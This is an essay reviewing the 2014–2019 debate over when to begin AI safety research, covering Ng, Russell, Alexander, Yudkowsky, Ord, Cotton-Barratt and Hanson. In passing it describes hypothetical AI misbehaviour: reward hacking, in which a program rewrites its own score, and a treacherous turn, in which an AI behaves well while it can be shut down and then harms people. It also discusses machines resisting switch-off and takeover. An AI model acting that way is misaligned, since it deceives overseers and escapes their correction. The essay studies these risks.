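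This is a better argument for waiting than Ng's. An alchemist who feared the philosopher's stone would have been right, in a way, but could have done nothing about radiation. If AI researchers were in the same position in 2016, their work on safety would have been wasted however near the danger was. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it was fun to think about but couldn't be tested by experiment. But researchers may not need a theory of the mind to work on some parts of the problem. Russell's example of the factories and farmland, for instance, requires only an optimizer and an incomplete objective. Researchers could find out whether experiments on such problems were possible by trying some.

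The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in January 2017 with *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. The reply separates whether the core idea is right from how people discuss it, two questions that the outside view conflates.

### Harm that computers were already doing

Cegłowski's last complaint was about distraction. He imagined the atomic scientists worrying so much about the atmosphere that they forgot they were also making nuclear weapons. He thought the technology industry had built "a very powerful system of social control" out of surveillance and machine learning, while the people in charge of it were busy thinking about superintelligence.

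Others had different present harms in mind. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University whom Naam quotes, worried about trading programs crashing the economy and power grids overreacting and cutting off large populations. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who taught at Stanford, talked about software that buys up concert tickets before people can. In a 2016 Carnegie Council interview, *Artificial Intelligence*, he agreed that powerful computers could be very dangerous but saw this as an ordinary engineering problem. If self-driving cars kept running people over, he argued, people could say "That's a bad design" and fix it without needing to say that the robots were coming.

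This objection doesn't depend on a forecast, so it would hold even if human-level AI were twenty years away. But people who wanted to put present problems first disagreed about which ones. In *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, Rahtz (2017) describes setting out to argue, as Ng had, that unemployment was the most pressing issue. After some reading, Rahtz decided that automation would come gradually and ended up more worried about an arms race in autonomous weapons.

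Present and future harms are also harder to separate than the objection implies. A trading program that earns money for its owners while wrecking a market has an objective that omits the harm to the market. This is a small version of the problem Russell described, and work on it might help with both present and future harms.

### Two official reports

In September 2016 Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. Brooks and Etzioni were on the seventeen-member panel that wrote it. Horvitz, who according to GeekWire had conceived the study, sat on the committee that oversaw it. The panel's task was to consider how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030.

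The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It added that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. Russell agreed that there was no imminent threat, according to a news article that the website gotcha! reposted.

But the panel went further in its overview, writing that, unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". In the reposted article, Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, called this claim controversial. Russell was harsher, writing that the panel had given "no arguments or evidence whatever" and asking what evidence there could be that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. As far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never before said in public that their field's long-term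 goal was impossible. He compared the claim to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

Russell may have read too much into the sentence. A "race of superhuman robots" suggests the robots in films, and a person could think those impossible while expecting software to outdo people at everything one day. But the panel did not say it was making this distinction, and either way it gave no argument for its claim.

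The same panel thought AI "highly unlikely" to replace all human jobs within a generation, yet wrote that it was "not too soon" to debate how to share the wealth that AI would create. It also wanted more money for research on safety, privacy and fairness. So the panel accepted that society should prepare early for a distant economic problem, but it did not explain why control of advanced machines was different.

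The White House published its own report that October, after five public workshops, one of them on safety and control. The report agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AI with the full range of human mental abilities was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

Unlike the Stanford panel, the 2016 White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* gave a reason for its view. It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears about superintelligent AI were justified, so officials didn't need to know whether they were. The government should work on existing security, privacy and safety risks, and also invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

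For a policymaker, this is more useful than a forecast, because it still works if the forecast is wrong. The difficulty is the word "almost", because some preparations are worth making only if the fears are justified, such as working out how to keep control of a machine more capable than its operators. A government that dealt only with present risks might start on those too late. The White House report partly allowed for this by including long-term research and calling for some attention to harmful superintelligence as a matter of prudence. That is close to what the open letter of January 2015 had asked for, though a reader would not have guessed it from the headline of Mlot's (2016) PCMag article, *White House: We're researching AI, but don't worry about killer robots*.

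### Why researchers dismissed the warning

Several people tried to explain the skeptics' attitude by their motives. The skeptics may have feared another collapse in funding, and LeCun's remark about hype is direct evidence that he did. But by 2016 the largest technology companies were spending heavily on AI, and the official texts show more fear of the public than of disappointed investors. The AI100 panel warned that fear and suspicion could slow AI down or "drive it underground", and that it would be "a tragic mistake" if misunderstanding and "scare-mongering" turned people against technology that could benefit everyone. Atkinson (2016), in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, urged policymakers not to hold back AI innovation. Both were worried about a backlash or heavy regulation rather than another AI winter.

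Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, suspected that the White House writers had compared AI to mobile computing to avoid alarming people, knowing that AI would matter far more. He suspected this mainly because he thought them too clever to believe the comparison.

Russell suspected "tribalism", meaning that researchers were defending their field against what they took to be attacks. Skeptics did often bring up other people's credentials. Brooks noted that the alarm came from prominent people "who are in tech but not AI". LeCun said that most of those who asked how a superintelligent machine would keep its safeguards were not AI researchers "or even computer scientists". Kaplan said that Hawking was repeating what others had told him. Naam organized his whole post as a contrast between Musk, Hawking and Gates on one side and "actual AI researchers"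 on the other.

Trusting specialists is normally reasonable and need not be tribal, but here the specialists disagreed. Alexander answered Naam with a list of eminent AI researchers who expected superintelligence or took its risks seriously, including Russell, David McAllester, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A commenter objected that people who believe in powerful AI are more likely to enter the field. Alexander replied that this objection was fine as long as the same critics did not also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, which would leave no one to trust.

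Rahtz blamed the press. After Musk, Hawking and Gates spoke up about the dangers of AI, journalists found the subject appealingly provocative, some researchers became defensive, and studying the risks came to seem silly. Rahtz's example is Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, who told a conference in 2015 that talk of a superintelligent machine making its own decisions was "absurd". But Suleyman had signed the open letter, and Alexander reports that DeepMind's founders had made an AI ethics board a condition of joining Google.

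Much other evidence supports this explanation. Brooks began his essay with films about murderous computers, and the AI100 panel began its overview with the "frightening, futurist portrayals" in films and novels. Reporters covering the panel's report then brought up killer robots again. A typical headline, from Digital Trends, was *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us*. Some of this probably affected how researchers answered, and it helps explain why so many of them argued against a film plot rather than what Bostrom had written. It does not explain Cegłowski's response, since he had read Bostrom's book.

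### Did the two camps disagree about dates?

Alexander thought the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. "The difference between skeptics and believers isn't about when human-level AI will arrive", he wrote, but about when to start preparing. Bostrom and Muehlhauser expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. In a table of predictions that Armstrong had compiled, the people who worried about AI did not generally give earlier dates than the people who didn't. The latest date was Armstrong's own, though he worked on the problem full-time at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

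Alexander found that the two sides nearly agreed even on preparation. Both thought that a couple of bright people should probably start on the preliminary questions, and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. The skeptics put more emphasis on avoiding panic and bans, and the believers on starting the work.

Horvitz fits this description very well, and so does LeCun when he talks about precautions. Ng fits it only partly, because he did not object to ten people doing the work but did not see how they could do it productively. The finding also corrects a common mistake, which a group of scientists advising the US Department of Defense made in 2017 when they dismissed talk of existential threats because there were "no present signs" of a revolution in general AI. Rahtz pointed out that the people who were worried had never claimed there were such signs.

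Brooks does not fit, because his whole argument was about dates. He called the worry "an immense waste of time" on the grounds that the danger was centuries off. Alexander's own list includes Legg, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, and two people whose forecasts differ that much will naturally disagree about when to begin. Armstrong's table shows that someone can expect AI late and still want to prepare for it. But dates still matter, because even work that takes fifty years can wait if AI is three hundred years away.

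The finding also doesn't cover people who thought there was nothing to prepare for. Whether LeCun was right about instincts, Etzioni about autonomy or the AI100 panel about superhuman robots didn't depend on how close human-level AI was. Cegłowski, in a talk a year and a half after Alexander's post, also rejected the argument itself rather than its timing. Alexander was right about the skeptics who accepted that the danger was possible in principle, but not all of them did.

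Alexander thought the real disagreement among those people was about speed. If progress is gradual, it may be safe to deal with the problem when it comes. In a fast takeoff, where AI goes from human-level to superintelligent within days or months, the work would have to be finished beforehand. The AI100 panel expected AI to advance gradually, "not in sudden, unexpected jumps". McAllester, who was on the worried side, agreed to some extent. He thought the first general AI would be too weak to be dangerous and would make "an excellent test bed" for safety methods. Anyone who shared his view could leave much of the work until then. Alexander saw less evidence than he would have liked that most researchers with opinions on the subject understood the possibility of a fast takeoff.

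## 2015 to 2019: the replies to the Mars analogy

Ng's critics mostly answered him with their own analogies: an asteroid, a different voyage to Mars, and the physicists who first worked out how to release nuclear energy. Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky also argued directly that people who waited for the danger to become clear would wait too long.

### Russell's asteroid

Russell replied to Ng by name in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in an article adapted from it. He argued that a distant risk "can still be cause for immediate concern", because when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on how far off the problem is. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, the world would begin an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, since nobody could say in advance how much time the project needed.

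The reasoning comes down to a subtraction:

latest safe start = arrival date − lead time

If deflecting the asteroid takes 30 years, people must begin by 2039, and if it takes 60, they should have begun in 2009. Ng guessed at the arrival date but never at how long preparation would take. Nobody can know it is safe to wait without some idea of both.

This argument does not require superintelligence to be close. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Russell wrote that there were "probably decades in which to plan". By early 2017, Ng also allowed that superintelligence could be decades away, so they disagreed less about the timing than about what to conclude from it.

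The asteroid is a convenient example for Russell because astronomers would know that it was coming, when it would hit, and roughly how to push it off course. AI researchers did not agree on whether superintelligence was coming, when it would arrive, or what to do about it. The example refutes the claim that a far-off problem can always wait, but it does not answer Ng's other complaint, that he did not know how to work on this one productively.

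### Russell's voyage to Mars

Russell also thought the Mars analogy was false. It appeals partly because people feel that nobody would ever try to move billions of people to Mars, so the overcrowding will never happen. But companies and governments were already putting huge resources into more capable AI, with very little thought about what would follow if they succeeded. Russell offered a closer comparison, in which all of humanity sets off for Mars before anyone has worked out how to supply air, water or food there.

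The reply changes the kind of problem as well as the number of people working on the voyage. Overcrowding would trouble a colony only after it had done well for generations, while a lack of air would kill the settlers on the day they landed. Deciding which scenario is more like AI requires a feature-by-feature comparison.

Russell is right that people are working toward the outcome. Ng himself had compared AI to a rocket and said that engineers were building much bigger engines, which fits Russell's version of the Mars analogy better than Ng's. Ng could still answer that bigger engines of the same kind would never reach Mars, and in 2015 nobody could rule that out.

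Overcrowding also grows slowly and visibly, so settlers could see the trouble coming decades ahead. People disputed whether dangerous AI would give that much warning. The Stanford panel of 2016 expected that it would, but people who feared a fast takeoff did not.

An overcrowded Mars colony could recover by turning ships away or building more housing, but Russell doubted that people could recover from a superintelligence with the wrong objective. AI researchers often told him that "we can always just switch it off", which he compared to beating AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. Whether people can switch off a machine also depends on how capable it is, and they could certainly switch off the AI systems of 2015. Russell also rejected the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would take care of the risks. He replied that such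 a culture works when people point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them. Even accidents that humanity survives can set back the technology. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear power capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl accident.

Nobody knew how long preparation would take. A Mars colony might relieve overcrowding within a few years of noticing it, but Muehlhauser had guessed that making advanced AI safe would take several decades. If he was even roughly right, Ng's analogy is misleading about how long the problem takes to solve, which matters most in deciding when to start.

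Russell's argument about lead time leaves part of Ng's objection unanswered. Russell's travelers know that people need air, and engineers know how to supply it. Someone planning the same voyage in 1700, before chemists had isolated oxygen, could have done little about the air except study chemistry. If AI researchers were in that position in 2015, they could agree with Russell about lead time and still have nothing useful to do. To answer Ng on this point, Russell had to name something worth working on. His Scientific American article did this by proposing machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to let people switch them off.

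In his 2020 Slate Star Codex review of *Human Compatible*, Alexander admired how Russell disposed of elaborate arguments with a well-placed metaphor. He also noticed how little Russell asked readers to accept. Without assuming a fast takeoff, Russell claimed only that AI would surpass people at some point if technology kept advancing, and that "maybe we should worry about this". Hardly anyone could deny so modest a claim, and even Ng, who thought perhaps ten people in the United States could study the problem, could have agreed with it. But the claim is too modest to establish how much work to do now.

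### Rutherford and Szilard, September 1933

Russell also answered people who thought superintelligence was remote by arguing that eminent scientists are poor judges of what is remote. He made this argument in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), written for the online debate about Lanier's essay, in which Brooks also took part. His example was Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the age, who on September 11, 1933 dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a street. Russell concluded that the gap between an authority calling something impossible and somebody seeing how to do it can be hours, not centuries as Brooks had suggested.

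Rutherford was talking about a particular experiment, in which physicists used a new accelerator to fire protons at atoms. According to the Times report reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he accepted that a collision could release far more energy than the proton had supplied, but said that on average this was "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". He was right about that. He then made a much broader claim, that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine, and newspapers spread that version. The cable in the Otago Daily Times' *SPLITTING OF THE ATOM* (1933) reported to readers in New Zealand that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

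Rutherford may not have believed his own public dismissal of nuclear energy. Backreaction describes an argument by the historian John Jenkin that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he feared a new weapon. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, adds that Rutherford privately warned a minister at the War Office that nuclear energy might one day have a decisive effect on war. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford did not misjudge the technology but publicly dismissed a danger he took seriously in private. Ord points out that the public would have been badly informed either way.

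Szilard's idea relied on neutrons, which have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel them as they do protons. If an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the number of reactions would double at every step. After 67 doublings, one reaction would become more than 10²⁰, the scale needed for a useful release of energy. But Szilard knew of no element that did this.

On his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein called most of Szilard's 1934 patent "a confused mess". Its main example is a chain in which carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth, some of them in hypothetical double form. Each reaction sets off only one more, so the chain never grows. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might give off two ordinary neutrons for one, but that reaction uses up energy. Wellerstein concludes that the patent described neither a bomb nor really a reactor,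 and that a physicist of the time could reasonably have ignored it. Katja Grace gives Szilard more credit. In a passage from her case study included in AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, she writes that the patent's 1934 amendments described a critical mass and the potential for explosives.

The missing piece was fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons, which the chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938. Enrico Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction under a grandstand in Chicago (Wattenberg 1993, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*) on December 2, 1942 (Adams 2013, *Anniversary*). Szilard may have come up with the idea in one day (historians dispute the exact date), but physicists needed nine more years to make it work and almost three beyond that to build a bomb. The nine years matter more than the one day in a dispute about lead time, but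 they are still a small fraction of the centuries that Brooks expected for AI.

The precedent is less encouraging to Russell's side about how much an early start can achieve. Grace studied Szilard because people had cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI, Muehlhauser's old institute, published a summary of her study. The summary, *New report* (2015), describes mixed results. It is unclear whether Szilard meant his secret patent to hide the technology or to bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither. He did persuade colleagues to withhold sensitive results, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published a paper that led several powers to start weapons programs. Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on balance, but that project fell far behind for other reasons. The letter he and Einstein sent to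 President Roosevelt led to a government committee that does not seem to have sped up the later American program.

Nearly everything on this list that worked happened after the discovery of fission. In the five years before it, Szilard mainly gained a head start in thinking. Wellerstein considers this the real accomplishment, because Szilard "didn't have to play catch-up when fission was announced". The gain was modest, but it took one person's spare time and could have mattered a lot if Germany had been closer to a bomb.

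One chosen case cannot show that experts usually dismiss technologies shortly before they arrive. That would require counting all the dismissals, including the many that were right and that nobody retells. The AI pioneers who kept expecting human-level machines within twenty years are an equally good example for the other side. Ord thinks the history of technology is "littered with examples" of ideas that prominent scientists ridiculed shortly before they became reality, but he also warns against fitting one's expectations too closely to the atomic bomb. The 1933 case does show that a technology can succeed within a decade of an eminent scientist confidently dismissing it, which is enough to answer someone whose only evidence is that the experts aren't worried.

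### Alexander's five steps

Alexander's May 2015 survey of AI researchers' views drew many comments from readers who thought there was no point in worrying yet. He answered them on Slate Star Codex in *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work*, where he reduced the case to five steps:

1. If humanity doesn't destroy itself, it will eventually create human-level AI.
2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above human level.
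3. Such AI will eventually overpower humanity so thoroughly that our existence will depend on its goals being aligned with ours.
4. People can do useful research now that will improve the chances of getting those goals right.
5. Since they can start now, they probably should, because it is unwise to wait for a clear and present need.

Alexander was more than 95 percent confident in each of the first three steps but only about 50 percent confident in each of the last two. If he assumed the earlier steps were true when he estimated each one, the probability that all five are true is a little over one in five. He thought the stakes were high enough to make up for those odds. His readers had mostly accepted the first three steps and objected to the last two, so they and Ng doubted the same steps that he did.

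The readers' best objection was that work on AI safety in 2015 might look silly in hindsight. If Alan Turing had tried to solve computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box where German spies couldn't read them.

Alexander replied that the goal was to find out what kind of problem people would face, not to write a conscience for the machines of 2075. He pointed out that physicists already know the speed of light will be the main obstacle to faster-than-light travel, although they can't build a ship that goes half the speed of light. If Earth ever needed a faster-than-light ship within twenty years, it would help not to spend half that time rediscovering relativity.

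Alexander's main example was wireheading. People who can press a button to stimulate electrodes in certain parts of their brain may do so thousands of times an hour and lose interest in everything else. For a machine that learns from rewards, the easiest way to get more reward could similarly be to tamper with whatever measures the reward. Alexander remembered reading about a program that evolved computer code by breeding the highest-scoring versions and ended up with code that rewrote its own score, though he couldn't find the source. Researchers call the wider problem reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task.

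This answers Ng better than the asteroid example does. Programs that learned from rewards already existed in 2015, so people could study the problem without knowing how a superintelligence would work. Alexander's example from decision theory was less convincing. He worried that someone could control a machine by threatening it with an enormous punishment, however unlikely, because a large enough loss multiplied by a tiny probability still outweighs everything else. That problem arises only if the machine makes decisions this way, and nobody knew whether advanced AI would.

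Alexander defended step 5 separately, because researchers closer to the event would know far more about the machines. He gave three reasons not to leave the work to them.

One of Alexander's arguments was that early success could mislead researchers. Animals evolved for hundreds of millions of years without gaining protection against heroin, because none could make it until people learned to. A flaw in a machine's goals could likewise stay harmless until the machine was capable enough to act on it. A machine told to cure cancer does best by inventing medicines people will welcome, as long as they can shut it down. Once they can't, it could also get rid of cancer by killing everyone. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn. If it is real, tests on weaker machines are falsely reassuring, and researchers need theory to predict what those tests would miss. But the same worry applies to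 research done in 2015, which could only draw on even weaker machines. Alexander therefore had to trust philosophy more than critics such as Cegłowski thought it deserved.

Alexander's second reason was the possibility of a fast takeoff. He imagined giving a human-level AI a calculator, Wikipedia and a hundred times the processing speed, so that it did a day's work in about fifteen minutes. If it then learned to improve its own design, people might have no time to test it. He also thought that most of the hard discoveries might come well before human level. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, too recently for evolution to have redesigned the brain, so perhaps the human brain is largely an enlarged version of an older one. In that case, an AI as smart as a rat might already contain most of what a superintelligence needs. This is a reason to expect that getting from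 rat level to human level would take few new ideas, but it doesn't show that it would take only days, because engineers would still have to build and run the larger machine.

Alexander's last reason for starting early was that the research might simply take a long time. He cited a survey of researchers whose median date for human-level AI was 2040, then 25 years away. Philosophers had worked on Pascal's Wager, the best-known version of the enormous-threat problem, for 345 years without finding a fully general solution. The scientists at Dartmouth in 1956 had given themselves two months to teach computers to understand human language, and safety problems might also turn out much harder than they looked. The comparison with Pascal is a little unfair, since engineers may not need a fully general solution. But this reason doesn't depend on a treacherous turn or a fast takeoff, and a skeptic who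 accepted the first four steps would have trouble rejecting it.

Alexander asked only for more capable people in philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and AI to think about the problem. He did not want civilization to devote all its resources to it, and after Elon Musk's $10 million donation to the field, he doubted that money was still the main shortage.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Someone who puts off the work must expect to find out when it is time to begin. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that they won't, in an essay called *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly human-level AI.)

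The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students sitting alone reacted 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that people don't want to look panicky, so they try to appear calm while watching everyone else do the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

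Yudkowsky predicted that there would be many signs of progress in AI but never a clear alarm. He argued that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky also thought that AI researchers judged how far off advanced AI was by how hard their own work felt and how stupid their programs seemed, as Ng had done with his examples of failed phone calls and conversations. But work at the frontier, he argued, always feels hard. When he asked how long it took before one graduate student could reproduce the whole field's best work in a week, the most common answer was five years.

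He had also questioned experts at a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked the panel for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other suggested scoring 80 or 90 percent on a set of puzzles much like Selman's sentence about the Styrofoam table, on which programs then scored 50 or 60. Within a few months, programs improved unexpectedly on the puzzles but still scored below 80 percent. The silence suggests that the panelists had not based their long forecasts on any detailed picture of what would happen next, though it doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong.

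Another of Yudkowsky's examples needs a correction. He wrote that Fermi, three years before building the first reactor, was 90 percent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the exchange behind this claim. Fermi's first response to the idea was "Nuts!", but when the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him, he called it a remote possibility, meaning 10 percent. Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote. So Fermi recognized the possibility, but he and Szilard disagreed about how to respond to it. Ord traces the disagreement to two meanings of the word "conservative". Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the chance of a chain reaction, as a careful scientist avoids dramatic claims, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would work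 and take precautions. Ord noticed the same confusion between AI researchers and safety experts at the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico.

The best objection to Yudkowsky is that people can respond to smoke without an alarm. A laboratory or a funder does not need the whole world to agree before it acts. It can do more as the evidence grows, and decide in advance what evidence would make it start. Physicists responded to the discovery of fission in much this way. Ord reports that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. By the end of April 1939, the New York Times was writing about large fission explosions and German officials were holding a secret meeting. There was also no alarm in 1956, so the lack of one in 2017 can't by itself show that 2017 was the time to begin.

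The nuclear case also partly supports Yudkowsky, however. Several governments responded to the signal by trying to build the weapon, and the American effort then spent about three years under a badly run committee. Specialists may recognize the moment to act while the institutions around them do little or do the wrong thing. Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody who favored waiting had convincingly explained which event should start the work, or how much time would then remain.

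He suggested that people who planned to postpone work on alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend) spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could with something like current technology. They should then publish it, however inadequate. This would take a skeptic about four hours a year and would test the claim that nothing useful could yet be done. Ng had said that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, but he didn't mention having tried in any of his remarks about Mars.

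## 2014 to 2017: when early work on a distant risk pays

Russell subtracts lead time from arrival date, which assumes that a year of preparation is equally useful whenever it happens. But work done decades ahead might be wasted because people misunderstand the problem, or it might be many times more useful because it brings in others to work on it. Ord, Robin Hanson and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, each tried to work out what is worth doing early. All three expected advanced AI to matter enormously, but they disagreed about how much anyone should do about it yet.

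### The locked box

In the skeptics' best example, which Alexander's readers gave him, Turing tries to prevent computer crime in 1945 and comes up with a locked box for punch cards. Computer crime did become a serious problem, and few people understood computing better than Turing. But no network connected the machines of 1945, and strangers could not send programs to them, so he would have guarded against the thefts that were possible at the time. Working harder would have improved the box without protecting anyone from later kinds of computer crime.

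Hanson made the same point with a longer time gap in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He said people should build up a field of research just before they need it, and that doing so "way in advance is crazy".

Both examples show that capable people can waste their effort on a real problem, but some early work lasts. In 1945 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, wrote a classified report proving that no amount of computing power can break a certain kind of cipher. The proof still holds because it applies to secret messages whatever machine carries them. Someone worried about computer security in 1945 would have done better to study ciphers than boxes, but might not have known that.

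### Ord: research later, recruitment now

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord calls the main reason to wait "nearsightedness". He describes someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI was not the largest risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that policy mattered more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more the later it comes.

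Ord lists four reasons why other things are not equal:

- **Course setting.** If people are heading in the wrong direction, they gain more by correcting it sooner.
- **Self-improvement.** Skills and influence that last are worth getting early, as a degree is worth getting at the start of a career.
- **Growth.** Money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much work in two or three decades. Recruiting can grow faster than that, and Ord thought an early hour spent on it could well produce a hundred hours later.
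- **Serial depth.** Some work has to happen in stages, as builders must finish one story of a skyscraper before they start the next. Ord was least sure of this reason, because the examples he knew from business needed a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord concluded that people should spend most of the next decade recruiting, training and deciding what to work on, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought research on specific risks done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while recruiting, training and choosing a direction could have ten times the value they would have later.

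Ord therefore already agreed with much of what Ng would say the following year about unproductive research, but he still wanted people to start. He also allowed some exceptions, since a little early research could show whether the risk was credible, make the subject respectable to academics, and hold together a movement that would struggle to survive on abstract ideas alone.

Ord's guess about growth looks reasonable, at least for money. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates that funding in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, grew by roughly 37 percent a year from 2015 to 2021, far more than a bank pays in interest. But recruiting achieves nothing unless someone eventually does the research. Ord also warned that a movement that grew too quickly might lose sight of its values or collapse.

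### Cotton-Barratt: preparing for the unlikely early date

Ord planned around the survey medians, which put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out that such AI might come much sooner, and that this is a reason to do some technical research right away.

He compared two cases, one in which AI arrives within 20 years and one in which it arrives in the 50 years after that. If it comes late, many people will have time to work on the problem, and they will probably be richer and give it more attention. If it comes early, only the people already available can help. Each additional year of work on a problem usually achieves less than the one before, so a year of work does more good in the early case, where less work will be done in total.

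To put a number on this, Cotton-Barratt assumed that people have almost no idea how hard the problem is, so that their guesses range over several powers of ten. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The value of one extra researcher-year is therefore proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total that people will put in before they need the answer. This gives a formula for comparing the two cases:

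value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = (*p*ₑ ÷ *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₑ ÷ *n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ ÷ *r*ₑ)

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work it will receive. The subscripts e and l stand for early and late. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates and took the median for each ratio, which gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. By these estimates, early AI was less than a quarter as likely as late AI, but extra work on it was worth about three times as much.

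A second calculation gave the opposite answer. Cotton-Barratt assumed this time that work attracts more work, so that anyone who increases the total by 1 percent today keeps it 1 percent higher from then on. The value of new work then depends on how much each problem has already received. His colleagues' median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, so work on late AI was about 50 percent more valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two answers.

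The numbers deserve little trust. Only five to eight people answered each question, all at an institute that studies such risks. Work on early AI is worth 0.12 times as much as work on late AI if we use the lowest estimate for every ratio in the first formula, and 153 times as much if we use the highest. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

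But the reasoning does not depend on the exact numbers. Someone can agree with Ng that dangerous AI is probably far away and still have reason to prepare for the chance that it isn't. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord also starts from the uncertainty about dates, and argues that this uncertainty matters most for how people divide the work.

Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people would neglect the possibility that AI would arrive soon, because they hate to look silly. If the chance is 1 percent, AI very likely won't arrive soon, and afterward it will seem that there was never any chance, so few people will spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste.

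Donors had to weigh the same considerations. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by a nonprofit that advises donors, acknowledges that early efforts might prove redundant if others did the most important work later, when the risks were closer and easier to understand. But it adds that many researchers saw a 10 percent chance of very capable AI within ten years, and that a research field can take a long time to mature. GiveWell favored preparing, though it thought campaigning for regulation would be premature because people understood the policy options so poorly. Its position shows that someone can consistently support early research while thinking it too early for laws.

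### Hanson: wait for real systems

Hanson agreed that AI would one day deserve much attention, but he thought most of the effort should wait, because people would know more later and money saved now would pay for more work then. The only good reason he knew of to make an exception for AI was the possibility of a fast takeoff by a single AI system, which would leave no time to prepare once people saw the danger.

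In other scenarios, Hanson expected people to learn control the way they always had. In *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017), he argues that people developed most ways of controlling machines and organizations after seeing real ones misbehave. By his account, a thinker a thousand years ago could have done little to help control modern companies and government agencies, and people who waited for such organizations to appear could still work on the problem in time. In the 2019 interview, he said that engineers designing a nuclear plant do look for failures in advance, but they have a detailed plan and can ask what happens if a particular pipe bursts.

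In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) also expected failures to stay local. He imagines a taxi firm whose scheduling AI stops sending cars to the right places. The firm would soon notice and replace the AI. An AI that took over a whole company would be more like a manager who stops obeying the investors, which is bad for the investors but rarely threatens anyone else.

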